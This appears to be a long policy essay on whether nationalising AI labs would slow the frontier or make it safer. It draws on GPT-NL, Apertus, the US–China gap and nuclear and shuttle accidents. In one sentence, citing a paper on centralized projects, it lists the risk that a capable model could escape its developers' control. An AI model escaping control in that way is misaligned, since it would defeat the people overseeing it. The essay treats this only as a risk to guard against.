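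Inexperience is a more likely cause of Apertus's weaker results. The model was already about 11 points behind the comparable Llama model after the first stage of training, and the gap grew to 18 points after the later stage, which teaches a model to follow instructions. The project had a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors, and it was the largest job the Swiss computing centre's machine, Alps, had run. Engineers dealt with slow storage, a faulty chip driver and a bug that crashed parts of the computer. With those problems solved, they estimated that they could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips.

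Limited public computing slows the next version more directly. At its peak, training Apertus used 38 percent of the chips in the Alps supercomputer, which other scientists also need. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about how to share the machine. Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, almost eleven months after the original. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, it extended the earlier models rather than replacing them with a new one, and the larger version was trained on 2 trillion tokens beyond the original 15 trillion. Version 2.0 is due in 2027. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons would double three times in eleven months.

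The project also isn't trying to catch up. According to CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". For the migration office in the canton of Ticino, which translates sensitive personal documents, a trustworthy model matters more than a leading one. Apertus is therefore weak evidence of how fast the same universities could develop AI if the Swiss government told them to compete with those companies.

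### Where GPT-NL lost its time

The Dutch project GPT-NL is the clearest case of legal caution delaying a public AI model. The research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, an IT cooperative for universities and schools, announced it on 2 November 2023. They expected a first version by the end of 2024, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Consortium working on Dutch alternative to ChatGPT* (2023).

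| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | October 2024 | 16 June 2025 |
| First version | End of 2024, later mid-2025 | Pilots of a test version began in late February 2026 |
| Wider release | Second half of 2026 | The publisher DPG Media was still testing the model in November 2026 |

The project lost about eight months before training began. A 2024 plan by TNO scheduled agreements with data owners, privacy assessments and text preparation to finish by that September, but the work continued into 2025. The test version came out about eight months after training was due to end, so the later stages added little to the delay.

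The Dutch team behind GPT-NL used text whose owners had agreed to its use or whose licence allowed it, whereas the Apertus team used public text unless its owner had objected. The Dutch team also offered contributors a share of the income. Its hardest negotiation was with the country's commercial news publishers, who worried about what would happen to their articles once they were inside a model. In TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), product manager Saskia Lensink said the publishers' agreement convinced her that the data collection would succeed. The agreement brought in more than 20 billion tokens, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), or about 4 percent of the final total.

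Legal review will also limit later versions of GPT-NL. In February 2026, UKB, the consortium of Dutch university libraries, concluded that the model could never train on a large class of research articles in university archives (UKB, 2026). Dutch law lets universities put those articles online for people to read, but the publishers still own the rights. UKB also wanted doctoral graduates to be able to keep their theses out of the training data.

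Legal care was only one reason for GPT-NL's slow start. The project began with €13.5 million and had about 25 people spread over several organisations. Lensink said the main difficulties were the small team, the small budget and the wish to work lawfully and ethically. Some of the delay also came from negotiating an arrangement that had no close precedent.

Separately, the shortage of chips delayed GPT-NL by nearly six months, judging by the project's published figures. According to TNO (2026), the team trained a 26-billion-parameter model on 88 Nvidia chips between 16 June and 15 December 2025, which comes to at most about 385,000 hours of chip time. On 4,096 similar chips, the number Apertus used at its peak, the same training would have taken less than a week.

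The permission rule and the small computer both held GPT-NL back, and removing only one of them might not have helped much. GPT-NL had about 540 billion tokens of text, which it used three times, while Apertus had 15 trillion, nearly 28 times as much, so more chips alone would not have produced a model like Apertus. More text alone would not have been enough either, because one pass through GPT-NL's own data took about six weeks on the chips it had, and a single pass through 15 trillion tokens would have taken about three and a half years.

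A private lab can take a legal risk that a ministry-funded body would find hard to defend. Anthropic, for example, kept its place at the frontier and agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of their books. GPT-NL started late because it asked for permission first. But its founders wanted that rule, which was part of the project's purpose and a reason for customers to choose it. There is no sign that the delay came from individual officials protecting themselves.

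Much of this delay should not recur. Lensink said the legal framework had become clearer and that the team now had a settled way to collect and record data. Others can also reuse part of the training text, as *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes. A second version could start from the existing agreements, although owners may withdraw their material from future models.

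The pilots have been slow for practical reasons. TNO's staff install the model on each customer's own computers and test it for three to six months, so they began with five projects. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that the Dutch interior ministry paid for three of the five and that two of GPT-NL's founders ran the other two. The projects therefore gave little evidence of whether the wider market wanted the model. The developers reported that GPT-NL summarised text better than GPT-3, a model from 2020, which suggests that it was years behind the best models even on a task it was built for.

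### State and private developers in Russia and China

Comparing developers within one country removes some of the differences in law, language and access to chips. In Russia, the state-controlled bank Sber has kept up with Yandex, the country's leading internet company. Sber opened its GigaChat model to a limited group in April 2023, and Yandex added YandexGPT to its voice assistant in May. In February 2025, Yandex released YandexGPT 5 Pro, which it had trained starting from one of Alibaba's open models. That November, Sber published a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters that it said it had trained from scratch.

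Sber is a large bank that can pay for expensive projects without waiting for a yearly budget, which may explain why state ownership hasn't visibly slowed it. Yandex is an imperfect private comparison because a foundation with links to the state can block some of its decisions. Sanctions have also made it hard for both companies to buy the best chips, so the comparison can't show whether Sber would keep pace with a private lab free of those limits.

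In China, a publicly backed institute was initially ahead of most private companies. The Beijing Academy of AI presented Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021, a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used only some of them for each word, so the comparison overstates its relative size. Yang Zhilin, who worked on Wu Dao, later founded the private lab Moonshot.

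Private companies have since moved well ahead. DeepSeek, owned by the founder of a hedge fund, became famous worldwide in January 2025, and Alibaba and Moonshot have released some of the strongest open models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory built its Intern-S1 model, released in July 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen3. A state institute can save time by building on a private company's model, but it then depends on that company to keep releasing its models.

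In September 2024 China Telecom said it had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips, a handicap that private labs mostly avoided. This supports the government's aim of depending less on foreign technology. Using Chinese chips probably slowed the work, but because of industrial policy rather than caution. The government can put similar pressure on companies it doesn't own. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that technical problems with the chips had delayed the release.

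The success of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also exaggerates the advantage of private ownership, because China has many more private labs than state institutes. If 20 private labs and three state institutes were equally capable, and so equally likely to build the best model, a private lab would build it 87 percent of the time. Comparing the average private lab with the average state institute would be fairer than comparing only the winners.

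### Why Beijing might leave its labs in private hands

The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government has little reason to take over the country's leading labs, because it can already steer them. The government can require companies to register models, decide who gets public computing power, place large orders and give informal instructions. A nationalised lab might lose its best researchers, test new ideas more slowly and answer mainly to officials. It could then fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers.

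Losing researchers would make a lab less capable, while answering to officials is closer to bureaucratic caution. The Cairo Review cites policy documents as evidence that Beijing sees these dangers. They promise better pay for skilled staff, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. These documents show what the government wants to encourage, but they don't show that fear of slowing a lab down has stopped it from buying one. It might also leave the labs alone because it already has enough control.

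The Cairo Review also describes conditions in which Beijing might take firmer control. The most important may be evidence that American or allied labs had passed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on companies whose incentives differed from the state's. Fearing that it was losing a race, the government might accept slower research in exchange for control. Even then, The Cairo Review expects officials to try tighter licensing and direct instructions before formal ownership. It warns that this steering could become heavy enough to drive away talent and discourage experiments, which would slow private labs much as state ownership would.

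### What the AI Index figure leaves out

Companies made more than 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. This figure compares industry with universities and government bodies, so a model from a state-controlled company such as Sber or China Telecom would count as an industry model. It is therefore not strong evidence that governments are bad at building AI.

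The figure also reflects how much each kind of organisation spent. In a 2023 essay, Schneier and Sanders estimated that one training run for a competitive model cost more than $100 million in computing alone. GPT-NL's starting budget was a small fraction of that. If governments pay for few large training runs, they will produce few notable models, however quickly their staff work.

No government has yet nationalised a lab that already had a frontier model, huge data centres and millions of paying customers, so the AI Index has no example of how quickly such a lab would develop AI under state ownership.

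## Whether slowing one developer would slow the frontier

Suppose a government takes over the leading AI developer, and government procedures delay that developer's next big advance by nine months. If the closest rival is three months behind and maintains its pace, it makes the same advance three months after the leader would have. The takeover then delays the frontier by only three months, and the state developer ends up six months behind its rival.

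With a delay of *d* and a lead of *L*, the frontier arrives late by

min(*d*, *L*),

the smaller of the two. If a government slows several leading developers equally, *L* becomes the time between the leader and the best developer that the government doesn't own. A very bureaucratic owner of one lab might therefore barely delay the frontier, while a mildly bureaucratic owner of every lab would delay it by the whole of *d*.

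Even if approvals delay every development cycle, the loss to the frontier is limited, because once a rival passes the state developer, the frontier moves at the rival's speed. The loss keeps growing only if the state developer would otherwise have improved faster than the rival. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic's scores on it were rising by 18.1 points a year, excluding its Mythos Preview model, and OpenAI's by 14.3. Two labs that started level and improved at those rates would be about three months apart after one year and six after two. These trends rest on few releases and may not last.

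### When rivals change pace

Rivals probably wouldn't keep exactly the same pace. In the next table, state ownership delays the leader's advance from month 12 to month 21. Without that delay, the rival would have made the advance in month 15.

| The rival's speed after the takeover | Rival arrives | Frontier is late by |
|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | Month 12 | Nothing |
| 10% faster | Month 13.6 | 1.6 months |
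| Unchanged | Month 15 | 3 months |
| 25% slower | Month 20 | 8 months |

A rival could speed up by hiring researchers who left the nationalised developer, as they do in jhallard's scenario, and by winning customers and using their payments to buy more chips. If the rival became more than 25 percent faster, nationalising the leader would make the advance come sooner.

A rival that had been learning from the leader could also slow down. One way to learn is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. Scaling01 thinks distillation explains some of China's recent progress but doesn't know how much, and adds that catching up is easier anyway because the leaders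 have already shown what works.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a follower can copy only what the leader releases. A state developer that continued its research but held back its releases could slow its imitators more than itself. The effect could be large if the government owned every American lab, but it would be small if the government owned only one, because imitators could switch to another American model.

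### One nationalised lab

The leading American lab is only slightly ahead of its rivals. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July. If the two models were about equally capable, Anthropic was three months ahead. The gap may have been smaller in cybersecurity, where the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, in the same month, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured.

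Nationalising Anthropic alone would therefore have delayed the frontier by perhaps three months at most, and by less if its researchers had moved to OpenAI or Google. Nationalising a lab in third place would have had no direct effect on the frontier, however slow the lab became.

State ownership of one developer could slow the others indirectly. Investors might put less money into the remaining labs if they thought the government would take those next, and the remaining labs might feel less pressure to hurry with one fewer serious competitor. Both effects would slow the frontier even if the state developer were not bureaucratic.

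### How far China is behind

If the US government merged all the American labs into one project, the next developer would probably be Chinese, and *L* would be the US lead over China. That lead is longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but estimates of it vary widely.

The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. AISI estimated that the most capable of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in overall ability since January 2026.

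Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, led to the lowest estimates of the gap between China and the United States. Analysts thought it could bring China within "weeks", according to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). But a single estimate leaves out how much the gap varies by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. It did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best US models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

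| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Overall ability of Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of tests | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Overall ability of Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Time for Chinese labs to match Mythos Preview | About 8.6 to 11 months |

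The last row is the closest to *L*. The others measure how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. If the American labs slowed down, the frontier would depend on how long Chinese labs needed to reach the current American level. The two lengths of time would be equal if both countries improved at the same steady rate, but scaling01 found that American models were improving faster. Its central forecasts of the catch-up time, counted from Mythos Preview's release in April 2026, were 8.6 months for Moonshot and 11 months for Chinese labs as a group. These forecasts assume that Chinese progress continues on its past trend.

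The true US lead could be longer, because US labs may have held back stronger models than those they released. China also has far less computing power. According to Just Security, the Federal Reserve estimated in October 2025 that the United States controlled about 74 percent of the world's high-end capacity and China 14 percent. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. But Gul points out that dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, so China would stay in the race even if one or two failed.

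As a working estimate for late 2026, a nine-month delay to a merged American project would probably hold the frontier back by seven to nine months. The same delay to a single nationalised lab would hold it back by three months or less.

### What merging the labs would do

A merger would also change how fast the American project could go. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence. Pooling computing power should speed it up, but the project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams could mean fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. Forethought doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects and concludes that the net result is unclear.

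The first two effects could cancel out. Suppose three equal labs merge, and the new owner's approvals add two months to every four-month cycle, cutting the project to two-thirds of its potential speed. The merged project keeps up with the old labs only if having three times the computing power of each makes its research at least 50 percent faster. That is possible, since the labs would stop duplicating each other's experiments, but nobody has measured it for a merger like this.

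Merging the American labs might also change their lead over China. Forethought thinks China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently. A merged American project might be harder to steal from, but Chinese spies would have more reason to try. If they copied the finished model, they could cut the lead from months to almost nothing, and bureaucratic delay would hardly slow the frontier.

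Forethought also points out that a faster American project could reduce racing, because a country that is far ahead has time to pause. This is the opposite of hoping that bureaucracy would slow development. But a government that had merged its labs to beat China might find it politically hard to stop and use that time. Forethought's best guess is that merging the labs would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power rather than because of its effect on speed. It describes its analysis as a rough research note with low confidence, which seems right because many of the effects work against each other.

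A government could also own all the labs without merging them. The 50 percent stakes in Senator Sanders's bill would come close to this. The labs would face similar political pressures but would not gain from pooled computing power, so a delay is more likely than under a merger. However, they would still compete with each other, and the least cautious lab would determine how fast the frontier advances.

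### State ownership in every leading country

If every leading developer in the world belonged to a state and lost nine months, the frontier would lose nine months too, because nobody would be left to fill the gap. Unequal delays make the result less obvious. Suppose procedures delay the American labs by 12 months and the Chinese ones by two, and the United States starts with a seven-month lead. The Chinese labs arrive nine months after the Americans would have without any delay, so the frontier is nine months late. In general, it is late by

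min(*d*<sub>US</sub>, *L* + *d*<sub>China</sub>).

Even a small delay in China therefore adds to the effect of a large one in the United States. But China's government has less reason to take over its labs, as The Cairo Review argues, and its state companies have built nuclear reactors quickly, so *d*<sub>China</sub> might be close to zero.

Private developers in other countries could also catch up unless governments stopped them from getting chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only countries with internationally certified AI regulation be allowed to import advanced chips, and that the United States and its allies train the largest models in a joint public-private project. The project would start with a pilot, grow in stages, absorb the remaining projects, and eventually make agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks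 such controls are practical because only five to ten companies can train frontier models and many steps in making the chips have only one to three suppliers. But control over chips may already be weaker than in 2024. Gul reports that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026 trained without Nvidia hardware.

Belfield accepts that the institutions may take years or decades to build, and that regulators could eventually have to approve each frontier training run in advance. Belfield expects the extra burden to be small because companies train such models only once or twice a year and already plan them carefully. But the burden would be small only if the reviews overlapped with the planning, since two separate two-month reviews would take up a third of the year.

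Other proposals for joint projects allow for delay more openly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes that a single international body develop advanced AI and that everyone else be banned from doing so. While the ban held, the consortium could move as slowly as its members wanted, because nobody could lawfully overtake it. If the ban failed, developers who broke it would pull ahead, and the consortium's caution would no longer slow the frontier.

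Joint projects don't have to be slow, though. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill discuss the consortium that launched the first commercial communications satellites. Its founding countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964, and its first satellite was in orbit the following April. The permanent agreement didn't come into force until 1973. Intelsat could start quickly because the American member held a majority of the shares and had ordered the satellite before the consortium existed. An AI project with equal partners would probably take longer.

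### Whether the rules would survive a race

All these calculations assume a delay, but a government that nationalised its labs to win a race would have a strong reason to remove it. The Manhattan Project got exemptions from the normal purchasing rules, and an AI project with the president's support could presumably get them too.

People who expect delay anyway can reply that governments rarely waive every requirement. In 2020 the US government wanted covid-19 vaccines so badly that it paid manufacturers to make doses before anyone knew whether they worked, which removed months of waiting. But that October the FDA told companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the last dose before it would consider emergency authorisation. President Trump complained publicly that this would make it harder to approve a vaccine before the election. The FDA kept the requirement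 and authorised the first vaccine on 11 December.

This is a good example of a partial waiver, but it does little to support the argument for delay. The requirement probably added a few weeks to a program that finished in under a year, when vaccines usually take several. The government kept the rule that protected patients and removed most of the others. An AI project could likewise keep a short safety review and drop the long waits for money and chips.

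The US government's limited political attention is a better reason to expect some delay. As Forethought notes, "there's only one President". Officials can waive a rule once for a big purchase, but avoiding reviews that recur with every model requires either a permanent exemption from Congress or repeated intervention by someone powerful. If the president moved on to another crisis, the ordinary procedures could come back. But Forethought argues that fewer projects would each get more attention, so a single national project could keep its waivers more easily than several competing state-owned labs could.

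A waiver also matters more when the state developer has a larger lead. If officials waived six months of the single nationalised lab's nine-month delay, the frontier would still arrive three months late, because the lab's lead is only three months and its rival would have arrived by then anyway. For a merged project with an eight-month lead, the same waiver would cut the frontier's delay from eight months to three. Bureaucracy could therefore slow AI most under a merged national project, but the government would also have the strongest motive to remove it there, and the most attention to spare for doing so.

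## Whether a slower public developer would be a safer one

A developer that takes longer over each model can spend more time testing it. A state developer would also have no investors waiting for revenue, and its procedures would give more people a chance to object before anyone used a new model. These differences could make one of the world's most powerful AI systems less dangerous, even if other developers did not slow down.

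The safety benefit of a delay depends on how staff use the time. Staff waiting for chips have no new model to test, while staff waiting for approval of a finished model can keep looking for flaws. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each week of testing has a 10 percent chance of revealing it. Eight weeks of testing would find the flaw 57 percent of the time, and sixteen weeks would find it 81 percent of the time. If the extra eight weeks went to paperwork instead of testing, the chance would stay at 57 percent.

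Someone also has to act on what the testers find. If officials acted on half the warnings they received, sixteen weeks of testing would prevent harm in 41 percent of cases. A developer that tested for eight weeks but acted on nine warnings in ten would prevent harm in 51 percent of cases.

### Which dangers officials would notice

Fear of blame makes officials careful about harm that people can see and trace to a decision. If a government chatbot insults a foreign leader, journalists will ask the same day who approved it. Officials have less reason to fear blame for a model that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic, because any pandemic would probably come after the person who approved the model had moved to another job.

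The blame an official can face is also limited, because they can lose their career only once. In a hypothetical case, a catastrophe does a million times as much damage as an embarrassing answer but brings the official only ten times as much blame.

| | Chance | Damage | Blame | Expected damage | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing answer | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

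An official who divided review time according to expected blame would spend 50 times as long on the embarrassing answer as on the catastrophe, although the catastrophe has 2,000 times the expected damage. A state developer could therefore be very slow and still neglect the worst risks. This doesn't show that private labs are safer, because their executives have a similar ceiling. Much of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations, who can't vote against the government that owned the developer.

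A developer can delay a model's public release while its own staff, or the armed forces, keep using it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists several dangers that could arise before release: spies could steal the model, its developers could misuse it, or a sufficiently capable model could escape their control. A long review before launch would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but do little about these dangers.

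Opponents of government control over AI often point out that governments restricted civilian nuclear technology while racing to build weapons. The US arsenal grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Companies needed a licence to build a power reactor, and Rothwell (1992) notes in *Can Nuclear Power Compete* that a 1971 decision extended the requirement for environmental impact statements to reactors.

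The government was less strict with its own facilities. The Energy Department, which is responsible for making nuclear weapons, mostly regulates the safety of its own laboratories and plants. In 1999, GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* found that since 1988 the department had issued enforceable rules in only two of the eleven safety areas it had proposed. Federal law also exempted some contractors, including the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, from fines for breaking those rules. A contractor-operated AI laboratory could get similar treatment.

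An agency that writes its own safety rules can also relax them when it wants to move faster. While promoting new reactors, the Trump administration has been removing a requirement to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, rather than just below the legal limit. Without that requirement, workers could receive up to five times more radiation, according to Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026). The legal limits remain, and scientists disagree about how much harm low doses do.

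The contrast between civil and military nuclear technology isn't perfect. The US government promoted civil reactors as well as restricting them, and *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market institute AIER, criticizes the grants, tax preferences and insurance support the industry has received. Governments also became more careful with weapons once people could see the harm. Public alarm about radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But the signatories continued testing underground, and the US arsenal kept growing until 1967. A state AI developer might likewise fix whatever had caused a scandal without slowing its military work.

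### Warnings that state bodies overrode

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. Fans cooled each reactor by blowing air through it and up a tall chimney. The physicist Sir John Cockcroft warned that the uranium could catch fire and release radioactive material through the chimneys, and recommended filters. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025), the builders disregarded this advice until late in construction, so they had to fit the filters on top of finished chimneys. Engineers called the filters "Cockcroft's follies". Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* adds that critics mocked them as an expensive delay.

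The timetable affected other decisions too. In 1950 managers wanted to trim metal from the fuel cartridges to improve the first reactor's performance. Lowry (2017) reports that they had the work done on site because there was no time to send the cartridges back to the factory. By 1957 the government also wanted material for a hydrogen bomb, which it hoped to test before an international ban.

That October, the operators heated the first reactor to release energy that radiation had stored in its graphite, a procedure for which they had no full operating manual. The core caught fire and burned for days. The official inquiry blamed the operators for heating the core a second time, too soon and too fast. But the official historian, Lorna Arnold, later concluded that the exact cause was unclear. According to Nuclear Engineering International, she thought a cartridge of uranium, or one for making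 tritium, might have failed.

Cockcroft's filters trapped roughly 90 percent of the escaping radioactive material, Countryfile reports. This is good evidence that a precaution can look like needless delay until it works. But the filters existed because one eminent scientist insisted on them, and the ordinary procedures had produced chimneys without any. Secrecy then limited what others could learn from the fire. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report, which the government didn't release until 1988.

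At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, engineers had measured one of the reactor's most dangerous faults more than two years before the accident. Operators shut the reactor down by dropping control rods into the core. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to fall, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the nuclear reaction there. According to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, tests at Chernobyl's fourth reactor and at Ignalina in Lithuania revealed this effect in December 1983. The institutes responsible for the design considered the problem, but the planned improvements came slowly or not at all.

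*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, blames unclear responsibility and poor communication between designers, operators and regulators. Many of those involved apparently thought that the conditions in which a reactor fault mattered would never occur. The Soviet Union had also failed to act on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned American plant.

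On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps for a short time. IChemE, the institution for chemical engineers, reports that the plan disabled most of the emergency shutdown systems, partly so that the operators could repeat the test if it failed. The managers had sent this plan to the regulator in January. They got no reply and took the silence as approval, so the regulator's slowness did not delay the test. On the day, the operators had to wait about ten hours because the local grid needed electricity, which left the test to a less prepared night shift.

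Soviet experts at first blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident, and the IAEA's advisers accepted this explanation in 1986. In 1992, after two more Soviet investigations, the advisers put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. *Three Decades after Chernobyl* notes that their revised report still put some emphasis on operator errors and a weak safety culture. A state that owns the designer, the plant and the regulator has a reason to blame a few operators instead of the design.

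NASA, the US space agency, also knew of a fault in its space shuttle. On several flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. In 1985 NASA formally barred further launches until engineers resolved the problem, then waived the bar six times in a row.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA to delay the next morning's launch of *Challenger* until the temperature reached 12°C, the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. They feared that cold would stiffen the boosters' seals. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted to wait until April. The company's managers then talked privately, told their head of engineering to think like a manager, and withdrew the objection. *Challenger* launched at about 2°C and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing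 all seven people on board.

The engineers' case looked weak that night because they showed mainly the flights with damaged seals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later compared all the flights and found seal damage on all four of the coldest, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. NASA's managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by asking the engineers to show that a launch would be unsafe. They also wanted to fly far more often, and this launch had already been delayed several times.

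In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had followed its procedures, and that each successful flight with damaged seals had made the damage seem more normal. She rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to stay on schedule. If she is right, more reviews of the same kind might not have helped. The engineers' objection to the launch also never reached the senior officials who gave final approval, even though many people reviewed the decision.

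Staff at both Chernobyl and NASA already knew about the dangerous faults, so more time for testing would have helped less than giving someone the power to halt work. Earlier delays had also made people more eager to proceed. A state AI developer that had waited two years for its chips might shorten its safety tests to make up the time.

*Challenger*, Chernobyl and Windscale show that governments set deadlines of their own, even without investors. The accidents don't show that state bodies are more reckless than companies, because private companies have also put off safety work. In 2008, engineers at the private owner of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant estimated that a tsunami there could be more than 15 metres high. The company ordered further study instead of building better defences, and a tsunami of about that height wrecked the plant in 2011.

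### The strike on the school in Minab

A more recent dispute concerns the Pentagon's use of Maven, an AI system supplied by Palantir that combines images and other intelligence to help officers choose targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February that year. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

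In press reports, US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

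Old intelligence could have led to the same mistake without any AI, so the case is weak evidence about the software. If the officials are right about the ignored warnings, part of the problem was that people were choosing targets faster than they could check them. State ownership of Palantir and Anthropic, which were both private, would not have slowed the war. It might have removed an objector, because Anthropic could refuse to allow some military uses of its models and accept the consequences, while managers at a state developer would have to refuse their own employer.

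### Who breaks more rules

Routine rule-breaking offers a broader comparison of public and private facilities than famous disasters do. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) studied US environmental law, which applies to both. It compared 532 publicly owned power plants and hospitals with 3,579 private ones under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. It also examined 4,277 water utilities, most of them public, from 2010 to 2013. The analysis adjusted for differences such as facility size and local income.

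| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking any air rule during a year | 9% more likely |
| Being a high-priority violator of air rules | 20% more likely |
| Breaches of health standards for drinking water | 14% more |
| Missed water tests, reports or notices | 29% more |
| Being fined after breaking air rules | 20% less likely |

Konisky and Teodoro explain this through politics. A company can often pass the cost of obeying a rule on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. Regulators also find public bodies harder to punish, because a fine takes money from the public they are meant to protect, and the environmental agency can't threaten to close the Navy.

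Some of the gaps are large as percentages but small in absolute terms. Public ownership raised the yearly chance of breaking an air rule by only about one percentage point, and the difference was not statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility. Regulators were also slightly less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but that result could easily be due to chance.

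Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson found a more mixed pattern under the Clean Water Act, according to the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. They studied 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. City sewage works broke pollution limits more often than private facilities did, but other government sites, such as hospitals and power plants, broke them less often. Government sites also broke fewer rules after a regulator punished them, while punishment had no significant effect on private ones. Public owners may therefore comply better when a regulator is willing to punish them.

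The American reactor sales that Davis and Wolfram linked to higher output also help test whether a stronger commercial motive makes owners careless. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, made the same comparison for safety and found that the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation.

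These improvements are uncertain because the events are rare. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the sales did not clearly make reactors less safe, so this evidence does not support the fear that competition would lead owners to cut corners.

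Nearly all the sellers were private, so the sales are weak evidence about state ownership, but they suggest that output and safety can improve together. A competitive owner loses income when an unsafe reactor shuts down. But Hausman warned that this incentive depends on a strict regulator with the power to close a plant, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. An AI developer doesn't automatically lose money when its model is dangerous, so commercial pressure would protect the public less unless a regulator could stop the model.

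### When delay would buy safety

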